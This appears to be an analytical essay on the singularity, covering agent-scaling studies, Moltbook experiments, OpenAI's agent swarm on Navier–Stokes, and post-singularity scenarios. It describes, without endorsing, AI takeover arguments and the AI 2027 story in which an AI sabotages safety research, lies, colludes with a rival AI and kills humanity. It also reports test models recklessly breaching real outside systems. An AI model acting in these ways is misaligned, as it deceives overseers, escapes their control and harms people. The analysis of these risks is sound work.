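| Number of agents | Worth, if ρ = 0.1 | Worth, if ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99 |

With a correlation of 0.1, increasing a team from 100 to 10,000 agents adds less than one independent opinion. More varied agents raise the ceiling. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found diminishing returns in teams of identical agents and in mixed teams, but the mixed teams levelled off later. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate from a small trial whether a team has reached a hard ceiling. These ceilings apply when all the agents answer the same question, but not when, for example, a thousand agents each prove a different step of a theorem.

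### Whether intelligence explosions are social

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three researchers connected with Google, go further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* and reject the idea of a single superhuman mind as "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds rather than from better individual brains. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned, and writing and law let institutions outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the whole economy, so the system was, in a sense, more intelligent than the scribe.

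Their other evidence is an earlier study in which Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through hard problems by simulating an argument between several points of view. The models developed this behavior in training that rewarded only correct answers. When the researchers encouraged it, the models became more accurate.

The historical argument leaves out the growth of individual brains. Human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, and the research that links primate intelligence to social life does so by comparing group size with brain size. Better brains and better societies seem to have developed together. People also had little choice but to work in groups, since nobody can double their own brain size, whereas a company can train a larger model.

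The evidence from reasoning models suggests that debate helps reasoning, but it shows that one model can produce the debate by itself. A "society" of this kind could fit inside the single machine that Good imagined.

Evans and his co-authors are more persuasive about control. They doubt that the usual way of training a model, in which people correct its answers much as a parent corrects a child, can work for billions of interacting agents. They would rather build institutions with fixed roles, just as a court has a judge and a jury no matter who fills those positions. For instance, government AIs could audit the AIs that companies use to hire people. Such institutions would be useful even if Evans and his co-authors are wrong about how superintelligence will arise. They also write that the intelligence explosion "is already here", but their evidence is that people and agents have begun to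 work together in new ways, which falls well short of Good's runaway process.

### Moltbook

If large numbers of connected agents were enough to produce a higher intelligence, Moltbook should show signs of it. Moltbook, which Musk called the beginning of the singularity, is a discussion site for AI agents, similar to Reddit. It opened on 28 January 2026 and within weeks had more than two million registered agents. People were probably involved in some of the posts. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes the site as "a uniquely messy corpus", but also cites an analysis that found tens of thousands of agents acting on their own.

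*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) examined over 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents, and found many of the statistical patterns that human communities show online. This is weak evidence that the agents form a society, because a site that shows popular posts to more readers can produce some of these patterns even if the readers hardly respond to one another. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) considers whether the activity is only a thin imitation of human behaviour, or whether agents might be social in a way unlike human conversation.

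Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for changes over time. The average content of the posts soon stabilized, but individual agents did not become more alike. They barely adjusted to feedback or to the agents they talked with. No agent remained influential for long, and agents sometimes made up the influential figures they named. By Turchin's definition, these agents are a crowd rather than a metasystem, because nothing at the level of the whole directs them.

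For the Superminds test, Li and colleagues had disguised agents post tasks on the site to see how the other agents would respond. The hardest tasks were questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult problems. For the next hardest tasks, the disguised agents spread the facts needed for a school arithmetic problem across several comments. For the easiest, an agent only had to read the last number in a sequence and post the next one.

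| Task | Posts | Posts without a reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct answer in 4 threads |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 replies correct |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies correct |

Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7% of the exam questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. Even on the 35 questions that received comments, the discussion produced the right answer only three times, compared with five for GPT-5.2 and seven for Claude. More than three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant. When the researchers removed the answers and gave the remaining discussion to nine models as a hint, three improved, five got worse and one stayed the same.

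The arithmetic results are the most informative. Twelve of the 17 replies tried to solve the problem and 11 succeeded, so the agents could combine facts from different sources, although they seldom did. But nothing on Moltbook rewarded them for trying. The site averaged almost five comments per post, so the test questions received unusually little attention, although a few popular posts may account for many of those comments. The experiment is good evidence that intelligence does not emerge merely because two million agents share a website, but it is much weaker evidence about a patchwork in which agents are paid to do each other's work.

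### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows what agents can do when somebody organises them. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the company started groups of agents on several famous problems on 1 September. Agents could send messages within their own group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that smooth fluid flows always stay smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations, while others tried to disprove this.

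Almost 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new result. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used another AI tool to collect each group's best ideas, and shared them with the others. The successful group, which had around 10,000 agents running at once, found the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to write and check the proof in Lean. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

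The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. At least 10,000 agents took part, so each sent at most about 270 messages on average, or roughly three an hour. They wrote about 48,000 tokens per message, so most of the thinking took place within individual agents. This makes the system look more like a large research institute than a brain, whose cells do very little on their own.

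It was also run more like an institute. People chose the problem, divided the agents into groups, decided which result looked promising and moved resources towards it. OpenAI had given the groups their shared goal, and nothing in the account suggests that the network, though very capable, had goals of its own.

OpenAI's ten thousand organised agents solved a problem that had been open for about 90 years, while Moltbook's two million unorganised agents mostly failed to count. The comparison is not entirely fair, because OpenAI used a much stronger model and Moltbook's agents had no particular reason to cooperate. Still, it suggests that a network singularity would depend more on organisation than on size. That makes a spontaneous awakening less likely, but it also means that organising existing agents better could have large effects quickly, as Tomašev and his colleagues fear.

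### Forecasts of danger from networked AI

A network can also be dangerous without becoming a single mind. Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues (2022), in *Super-forecasting the 'technological singularity' risks from artificial intelligence*, argue that the use of AI in defence and security could eventually lead to a singularity. They treat the event as apparently inevitable and look for ways to reduce the risk. Most of their forecasts, however, are about ordinary computer security:

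- Defenders would use AI to recognise attacks, watch for suspicious activity and manage the computers of people working from home.
- Attackers would use AI to study defences and attack them automatically, to corrupt the data from which defensive systems learn, and to disguise real attacks with false alarms.
- Defences would often fail because researchers test them on old data, companies rely on old algorithms, and small firms cannot afford the best protection. Attackers could then target small firms in large numbers.

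"Superforecasting" normally means giving numerical probabilities for clearly defined events and scoring them afterwards. This paper gives no probabilities or scores. It bases its forecasts on a review of earlier research and a survey of data sources, and few of them have a date. Several of the dated forecasts are about 2021, although the paper came out in June 2022. It never explains how attacks on computer networks would lead to a superhuman intelligence. It ends by suggesting that people might form coalitions with like-minded superintelligences, an interesting idea that does not follow from the forecasts.

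The paper's forecasts were right in their general direction. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that in November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. This fits the forecast that attackers would use AI on a large scale better than it fits the more exotic forecasts about corrupted training data. The paper deserves only limited credit, because it did not say how likely any of this was, or by when, and because it was fairly safe to predict in 2022 that criminals would find uses for AI.

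Radanliev and his co-authors also worried about AI systems acting independently, and some cases from 2026 sound similar. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when its models entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests.

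These incidents are serious and show that one badly isolated test can affect organisations that never agreed to take part. They are not early signs of a network waking up. Anthropic concluded that its models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly. The people running the tests set the goals, and the models only used the network to reach other people's computers.

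## Scenarios for the world after a singularity

Writers have proposed dozens of scenarios for the world after a singularity. They differ mainly in how many independent powers remain, whether people direct them, and what becomes of human life.

Bostrom distinguishes a singleton from a multipolar outcome. A singleton is a world order in which one decision-maker, such as a dictator, an AI or a democratic world government, holds final power. In a multipolar outcome, several independent powers remain, human or artificial, and none can overrule the rest.

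| Scenario | Powers that remain | Do people direct them? | Human life |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | One AI, or several acting together | No | Extinction, or survival without power |
| Rule by a friendly AI | One | No | Comfortable but dependent |
| Human singleton | One | Yes, either a few people or a wide public | Depends on who rules |
| Competing AIs | Several | Perhaps at first | Insecure |
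| Economy of brain emulations | Many firms and cities | Copies of people do | Most copies work for a bare living, and other people live on investments |
| Abundance under human direction | One or several | Yes | Long and healthy, with little need to work |
| Merger with machines | Probably many | Yes, if merged beings count as people | Partly or wholly artificial |

One scenario can turn into another. For example, competing AIs might make a deal and take over together. Scenarios can also overlap, since a world of abundance might be a human singleton whose rulers happen to be generous.

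### Three earlier lists

In his 1993 essay, Vinge named human extinction as one possible outcome, but thought another might be scarier. Superhuman minds might still want human-like minds as components, much as people put chips in appliances, and some of those human-like minds might do nothing but process signals. In the best case, people would become their own successors and perhaps live as long as the universe. They would be kind to those who stayed unaltered, and might even let them believe they were the masters of godlike slaves.

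Unaltered people do not really stay in charge in any of these outcomes. Vinge thought nobody could confine a superhuman machine. He compared it to a person locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly, and thought the prisoner would find a way out over the years. This argument assumes that the machine wants to get out. He also thought that any rules strict enough to restrain a machine would make it less capable, so competition would favour machines without them. His list leaves out how superhuman minds would share power among themselves.

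Chalmers describes four options for humanity: extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration. In isolation, people and AIs live apart, perhaps in separate virtual worlds, which he compares to a culture that ignores progress elsewhere. Inferiority means sharing a world with more capable AIs. He doubts this would work, because the AIs would be so much faster, and he thinks it would make human lives less significant. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves.

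Chalmers's options describe humanity as a whole, so they have no separate category for a world in which ten people control a superintelligence and everyone else obeys them. The "inferiority" option also covers very different lives, from being pampered to being imprisoned.

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve "aftermath" scenarios in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), which fall into five groups:

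- **AIs replace people.** "Conquerors" get rid of humanity, while "descendants" give it a graceful exit, so that people regard them as worthy children.
- **An AI rules or guards people.** A "benevolent dictator" rules openly, a "protector god" helps in secret, and a "zookeeper" keeps some unhappy humans alive. A "gatekeeper" interferes only to stop anyone from building another superintelligence.
- **People and artificial minds live side by side.** Property rights keep the peace in the "libertarian utopia", and shared ownership and a guaranteed income do so in the "egalitarian utopia".
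- **People control a superintelligence.** Tegmark calls this the "enslaved god".
- **Nobody builds a superintelligence.** A surveillance state bans the research ("1984"), people return to a simpler way of life ("reversion"), or they destroy themselves first.

This is the fullest of the three lists, although its last group does not describe worlds after a singularity. Its main weakness is that a single scenario, the enslaved god, covers both an AI that serves a democracy and one that serves a tyrant. Tegmark acknowledges that the result depends on who controls the AI, but for most people that difference would matter more than any other in the list. The list also omits a scenario in which competition between rival superintelligences leaves people poor.

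The one serious argument for scenarios in which an AI rules is that a wise and impartial ruler could prevent wars that human governments keep starting. But people could not correct it. If its idea of a good life were slightly wrong, everyone would have to live with the mistake, possibly forever.

### AI takeover and extinction

The argument for expecting an AI takeover starts with training. Companies reward an AI for succeeding at tasks, but they cannot reliably check which goals it has acquired. Bostrom argues that gathering resources and avoiding shutdown are intermediate aims that would help with almost any goal. An AI far more capable than people would probably achieve its goals.

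Chalmers argues that an AI could cause human extinction without hating anyone. If a system valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, he says, people could not expect to survive in the long run, because sooner or later they would be using something it needed. An AI that valued people, but no more than other intelligent life, might still replace them with something that took fewer resources to run.

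Chalmers also considers a reason for hope based on Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational being must also be moral. If Kant was right, an intelligence explosion might also bring a "morality explosion". David Hume thought a rational being could have any values. Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. Relying on Kant's view would be reckless, since many intelligent people have been cruel.

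The best objection is that an AI takeover would not necessarily lead to human extinction. Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the sun's light, so an AI with the resources of the solar system could spare the planet and lose almost nothing. Even a very slight concern for people might be enough for it to do so. But the danger might come early, when all the factories are still on Earth and people could still build a rival AI. The AI might then kill everyone before it could spare them so easily. The case for takeover is therefore stronger than the case for extinction, which needs a further assumption about the AI's goals.

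Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are personal judgements. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra* (2026) reports that members of the AI Futures Project, a small research organisation, put the chance that misaligned AI causes extinction at 10% to 30%. An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers intended.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The same organisation produced the best-known story of a takeover, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and his co-authors included the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. They first wrote an ending in which people die out, because it seemed most plausible to them, and then a more hopeful one that starts from the same situation.

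In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at difficult tasks and, where nobody could check whether it was honest, for seeming so. Its goals are to continue its research and gain influence, and it gives human welfare about as much weight as most people give the welfare of insects.

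OpenBrain's safety researchers notice two warning signs. When they add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover that its tasks don't call for. But the probes often raise false alarms, so the evidence is not conclusive. A committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and its decision determines which of the two endings follows.

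In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 becomes an adviser that senior officials are unwilling to give up. It convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. In 2029 the two governments agree to stop their arms race and replace both systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1, but the treaty is really a bargain between the two AIs. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost all people with biological weapons because they are in the way of its factories, though it keeps scans of their brains.

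In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The staff cut the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. They then question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies. They shut Agent-4 down and build Safer-1, which has to reason in plain English so that people can read its plans. Safer-1 is still misaligned, and it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. With its help, the staff develop Safer-2, which has the goals they intended. A later version, Safer-4, is superintelligent by April 2028. By 2030, poverty has disappeared, AIs have organised a bloodless coup in China, and the United States dominates a new world government.

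The race ending assumes that leaders with only circumstantial evidence would not give up a two-month lead. Kokotajlo put a similar question to an audience of about a hundred people, some 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies. According to Qubit, they typically expected the first company to automate its research to be three months ahead of its rivals and to sacrifice only a third of that lead for safety. This was an informal show of hands, but it makes the assumption believable. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gives up its entire lead.

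The slowdown ending also assumes that researchers could fix Agent-4's kind of misalignment in about three months, once the AI reasoned in English and did most of the work. The writers call their technical assumptions optimistic. The ending also depends on political luck. Slowing down lets DeepCent catch up with OpenBrain, which pulls ahead again only because the president has made its American rivals sell it most of their computing power.

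Rodriguez and Cox summarise the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The second description is slightly too gloomy. The committee still controls the AIs in 2028, but the story leaves open whether it later hands control to elected institutions.

The team has since revised its dates several times. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, the team explained that 2027 had been its most likely year for AGI when the story came out, but its members' median dates were somewhat later. After a further update, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. The team gave no new date for human extinction.

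The forecast dates then began to move closer. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. METR's assessment of Anthropic caused a larger change in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the assessment implied AI was already speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the story. They all now expected that in 2027 AI would be able to replace a company's entire human research staff, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of this a little below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

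### A singleton under human control

In the slowdown ending, ten to twenty executives and officials control the world's most powerful AI. The argument that something like this could happen is that a project with a large enough lead could use its AI to overpower or outmanoeuvre every rival, and if the AI obeys its controllers, they would hold the resulting power.

Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but AIs in those roles might never refuse. *AI 2027* describes several ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Executives could secretly train their company's AIs to be loyal to them and to pass that loyalty on to successor AIs. A president could claim command of military AIs on the authority of the office. A politician could use strategic advice from a superhuman AI while denying it to opponents. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario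 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included AI companies among those who might seize power.

Making AI reliably obedient reduces the risk that it will overthrow its controllers, but increases the risk that they will use it to stage a coup. Obedience is therefore not enough to make AI safe, and someone still has to decide whom it should obey.

The strongest objection is that engineers who can make an AI loyal to a person can also make it loyal to the law. For example, they could train military AIs to refuse to help with coups. The plotters would also have to deceive their colleagues, and methods that expose an AI's hidden goals should expose its hidden loyalties too. In the slowdown ending, every committee member can read the others' conversations with the AI, which protects the members from one another but gives the public much less protection from the committee.

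A human singleton could be a tyranny, but it could also be a world government with wide support that prevents wars and stops anyone from building dangerous AI. If that government became corrupt, though, no rival state could oppose it or shelter its critics. It might also last much longer than any government so far, because AIs could keep watch and enforce its orders.

### Competing AIs

A multipolar outcome is the natural result if nobody gets far ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic had roughly equal models in November 2026, and several other companies were not far behind. Some people find the prospect of a multipolar outcome reassuring because AIs with different owners could watch and restrain each other. Hanson has argued that people should care more about keeping good laws than about giving AIs the right values. If AIs needed secure property rights to trade among themselves, they might also respect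 human property, even after becoming much richer than people.

That protection works only if taking human property would make the AIs' own property less secure, and it might not. Colonial powers often respected each other's property while taking land from the people who already lived there. AIs could likewise apply one set of property laws to themselves and another to humans.

Rival AIs might also stop competing. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems make a secret deal and design a joint successor to enforce it. In the slowdown ending, the American AI reports the deal to its own government, but China's leaders never learn what their AI has agreed to. Having two AIs would therefore not guarantee that either protected people from the other.

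Competition could also end because one side wins. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the example of two countries whose economies grow by 150% and 100% a year. If they start equal, the faster-growing economy will be about nine times as large as the other after ten years. A stable balance between several powers would therefore need very similar growth rates or an agreement to limit growth.

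### An economy of brain emulations

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the most detailed multipolar scenario. An "em" is a brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain accurate enough to behave like that person. Hanson assumes that engineers will be able to copy brains before they understand them well enough to build human-level AI in other ways.

He expects wages to fall almost to subsistence, which for an em means the cost of its hardware, energy and cooling. Suppose that an em costs $1 an hour to run:

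1. If a skilled em can earn $30 an hour, another copy of it brings in $29 an hour more than it costs.
2. Investors, or the ems themselves, therefore make more copies.
3. The copies compete for the same work, so the wage falls.
4. Copying remains profitable until the wage is barely above $1.

Better technology raises ems' wages only briefly. If each em becomes twice as productive, firms want more ems, and new copies soon bring the wage back down. If computers become cheaper, the wage can fall even further. Thomas Malthus made a similar argument about human population in 1798, but people take almost twenty years to raise a new worker. Ems, like the machine workers in Hanson's growth model, would multiply much faster, so the economy could grow enormously while each worker stayed poor. Hanson guessed that the economy might double every month or so.

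Hanson expected most ems to be copies of a few hundred unusually productive people. A typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human and spend most of its time working. He did not expect it to be miserable, since it would never be hungry or ill. A virtual mansion would cost little more than a virtual hut, but computer time would be scarce.

People with biological brains could no longer earn a living. Those who owned land or shares might become extremely rich, since savings that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Anyone who owned nothing would depend on charity or the state.

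Hanson assumed that brain emulation would come before ordinary AI, which now looks less likely. In 2026, AI was proving famous theorems, while nobody was close to emulating a human brain. But his argument about wages applies to any worker that its owner can copy cheaply. If ordinary AI can do a job for $1 an hour, neither an em nor a person can charge much more for the same work. The profits from rapid growth would then go to the owners of computers and anything else that stayed scarce.

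Another objection is that governments could limit copying, or require every new em to receive enough money to live on. A single country might find this difficult, because places with unlimited copying would outgrow it. A singleton could enforce such rules everywhere, so whether wages fall to subsistence depends on competition as well as technology.

### Abundance under human direction

Amodei set out the hopeful case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and predicted that it could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. This might cure most diseases and perhaps double the human lifespan. He argued that much of the progress in biology has come from a small number of discoveries, often made by the same few researchers. More researchers of that quality should therefore produce more such discoveries,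 although experiments and clinical trials would still take time. His 2026 essay covered what might prevent this future, including dictatorship, mass unemployment and AI that escapes control.

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's follow-up to *AI 2027*, proposes a route to abundance. In its Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would have several companies in several countries advance slowly and safely instead of racing in secret.

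In the plan Astral Codex Ten describes, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate about 98.5% of existing ones, and move these to data centres that each side could inspect. They would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at the level of the best human minds and use that AI to work on alignment. A yearly dividend would replace lost wages, starting at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million by 2035, after adjustment for falling prices. Such a steep rise is possible only because the plan ties the dividend to the supply of computing power.

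In 2040, people would give trusted AIs the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of seizing power, but would continue to make everyday policy. Humans would remain in charge, with the important exception that the AIs could veto a coup by the people they served.

The biggest doubt is whether the agreement would last. Astral Codex Ten itself points out that the Iran nuclear deal barely survived two years and that New START, the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026. Plan A would have to last more than a decade, while each side suspected the other of hiding chips. Its defenders answer that an agreement with good inspections does not require trust. They also think China would welcome an enforced tie because it is behind, though that reason would disappear if China caught up.

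In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do if all of this succeeded. Losing their jobs would be the easier problem, because they could turn to sport, study or raising children. But advanced technology might make those activities unnecessary too. Nobody would need to train for a marathon if a pill made them equally fit, and a robot might be better than any parent at raising a child. Bostrom suggests that people could still enjoy pleasure, beauty and activities they value for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial goals, as in a game. Some purposes would come from other people, since a friend who invites someone to a wedding wants that person there, even if a robot would be more charming.

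The book sets aside how the world would reach this condition, which leaves the political problem unsolved. People who live on a dividend cannot strike as workers can, because they have nothing to withhold. The slowdown ending compares such a society to a poor country with a huge oil field, because nearly all government revenue comes from AI. Its citizens would be rich only as long as whoever controlled the AI kept paying them, and they might gradually lose their influence without any takeover.

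### Merger of people with machines

Kurzweil expects people to keep up with machine intelligence by merging with it. He forecasts that tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect the brain to computers during the 2030s, and that by 2045 the combination will have multiplied human intelligence a millionfold. People would then be part of the superintelligence instead of competing with it or living in its care.

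Chalmers thinks that anyone who wants to match artificial minds in the long run will probably have to abandon the biological brain entirely. He describes three ways to transfer a mind to a computer. Destructive uploading freezes the brain and records it slice by slice. In gradual uploading, tiny devices learn to imitate individual neurons and replace them one at a time. Nondestructive uploading would leave the brain intact but would need a scanner far more precise than any that exists.

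Whether a person would survive being uploaded depends on whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. Some philosophers think that only living tissue can be conscious. Others, including Chalmers, think that anything with the right organisation can be, whatever it is made of. But a conscious upload could still be a different person. If a scanner copied someone's brain and left the original intact, that person would have no reason to feel that they had moved into the copy.

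Vinge saw a further problem, even for people who survive the transfer. A mind that never grew would start repeating itself after a few thousand years. If it kept growing, it might eventually have so little in common with the person who first chose to live forever that the merger would have slowly created a successor.

The most practical objection to merging with AI is that the human part would slow down the rest. By Thorstad's bottleneck argument, if the biological brain still did a tenth of the work, the whole mind could run at most ten times as fast as before. Agent-4, an AI in the AI 2027 scenario, thinks about fifty times as fast as a human. Merged people who had to compete with faster minds would have a strong reason to replace what remained of their brains.

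Enhancement could also create a new ruling class, which Vinge feared would be a "rather sinister elite" because people evolved to treat competition as deadly. He suspected that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one. This is a good reason not to assume that a superintelligence would be safe just because it had once been human.

### Which scenarios need a sudden arrival

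Sandberg points out that a singularity could unfold on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. In a struggle over power, "sudden" can mean within about a year of the first AI that matches the best human researchers. Speed matters because faster progress turns a small lead in time into a larger lead in capability. If one company is three months ahead of the next, its AI is about 19% more capable when capability doubles every year, but about 90 times as capable when it doubles every two weeks.

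| Scenario | Does it need a sudden arrival? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | No, though speed makes it easier | AIs could also gain trust and control over many years |
| Rule by a friendly AI | No | People could hand over power in stages |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Usually | The group needs a large lead, or control of AIs that others already rely on |
| World government by agreement | No | Governments need time to negotiate |
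| Competing AIs | No, and speed makes it less likely | Rivals must stay close together |
| Emulation economy | No | It needs cheap copying, not superintelligence |
| Abundance under human direction | No | Slower change gives people more time to correct mistakes |
| Merger with machines | No, and speed could prevent it | People must be able to keep up with the machines |

*AI 2027* assumes that the singularity arrives suddenly. In its scenario, AI surpasses the best human coders in March 2027 and the best humans at every intellectual task by December. It treats a pace up to five times faster or slower as plausible, so the nine months between these milestones could be less than two months or almost four years.

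Speed matters most when the committee makes its decision. If superintelligence were still four years away, OpenBrain could spend two months investigating Agent-4 without losing the race to DeepCent. It matters much less at the end of the race, because Consensus-1 waits until it is almost certain to win before it kills anyone.

Developers might be able to slow the process themselves. Chalmers proposes a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which the first advanced AIs are strongly averse to creating successors. People could then study each generation before deciding whether to allow the next. He admits that this is far from foolproof. The approach would also fail if a rival laboratory built an AI without that aversion, which is why Plan A relies on a treaty and inspections.

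## Scenarios without a sudden break

If governments agreed not to build a superintelligence, people could still lose control of society to much more ordinary AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this might happen even if AI improved only in small steps and never tried to take power. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over the work that institutions depend on.

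### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. They think it may matter even more that these systems cannot run without people. A king who let his farmers starve, for example, soon had no food for his army. Nobody has ever lived in a society without this dependence, so it is easy to overlook how much it protects people. If AI could do the work of both farmers and soldiers, people would lose that protection even if every law stayed the same.

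People matter to the economy as both workers and customers. Pay for work has made up about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Shops sell the coffee people want because people have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to other jobs, but AI might be able to do the new jobs too. Employers would have good reasons to switch, since AI can work all night and isn't covered by minimum wage laws. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make firms more dependent on it. As in Hanson's model of machine workers, wages might rise at first and then collapse, possibly before automation was complete, so rising wages would not prove that workers were safe.

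The loss could be relative or absolute. Suppose people begin with all the spending power in an economy. The economy then grows by 20% a year while their incomes grow by 5%. After twenty years their incomes are 2.7 times as high, but they control only 7% of spending, and most businesses serve AI-run firms instead. This is relative disempowerment. If demand from data centres also raises the price of land and energy by 10% a year, people can afford only about 40% as much of these as they could at the start. Absolute disempowerment begins when they struggle to meet their basic needs.

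Culture's dependence on people limits how harmful an idea can become, since an ideology that killed all its believers would disappear with them. If AIs wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated, a harmful idea could keep spreading however much it hurt people. An early example of machines preserving a piece of culture is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its conversations, which became training data, and later models from other companies took on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, though, and its spread still depended on people, who shared it because they found it fascinating.

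Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged governments to provide schools and extend the vote. Like *AI 2027*, they compare a state funded by AI to one funded by oil, which has less need to listen to its citizens. AI police would be less likely than human police to refuse orders, and might stop a protest before it began.

Oil is an imperfect guide, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. These examples suggest that good institutions can survive when a state needs people's labour less. They cannot show what would happen if a state did not need people's labour at all, because Norway still needs workers, and pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves.

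### Why lost influence would be hard to regain

People often use one institution to correct another, as when voters make a government regulate companies. But influence can also flow the other way. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both government policy and public opinion. Losses in the economy, the state and culture could therefore build on each other:

1. AI takes most jobs. People lose the power to strike and ask the government for an income.
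2. The government pays them out of taxes on AI. It used to depend on their money, and now they depend on its money.
3. If the government cuts the payments or ignores an election, people can protest, but AI police can contain them.
4. People can try to win over their fellow citizens, but AI systems choose most of what those citizens read, and the owners of the systems profit from the arrangement.

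At the first step, voters could still get a government to limit automation. By the fourth, they would have to regain influence over the government before they could do anything about jobs. Kulveit and colleagues call solving the economic problem through the state "shifting the burden", because it leaves citizens dependent on the state continuing to act in their interest.

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose customers to one that does not, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind its rivals. Making each AI obedient would not necessarily help. An honest AI adviser might correctly tell each firm that it would earn more by automating, even though the firms together were making people powerless. AI delegates that could bargain for their users might be more useful, and Kulveit and colleagues include them among their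 proposals. But the researchers say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

Owning shares in AI companies might not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landowners who were rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many of those landowners stayed comfortable, so they are a better example of relative disempowerment than absolute.

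*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) simplifies the argument to a causal chain in which capable AI leads to job losses, which leave people unable to afford to live. It concludes that much of the protection must come from managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs. These measures could prevent absolute disempowerment, but people would still depend on whoever paid them.

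### Harms that add up

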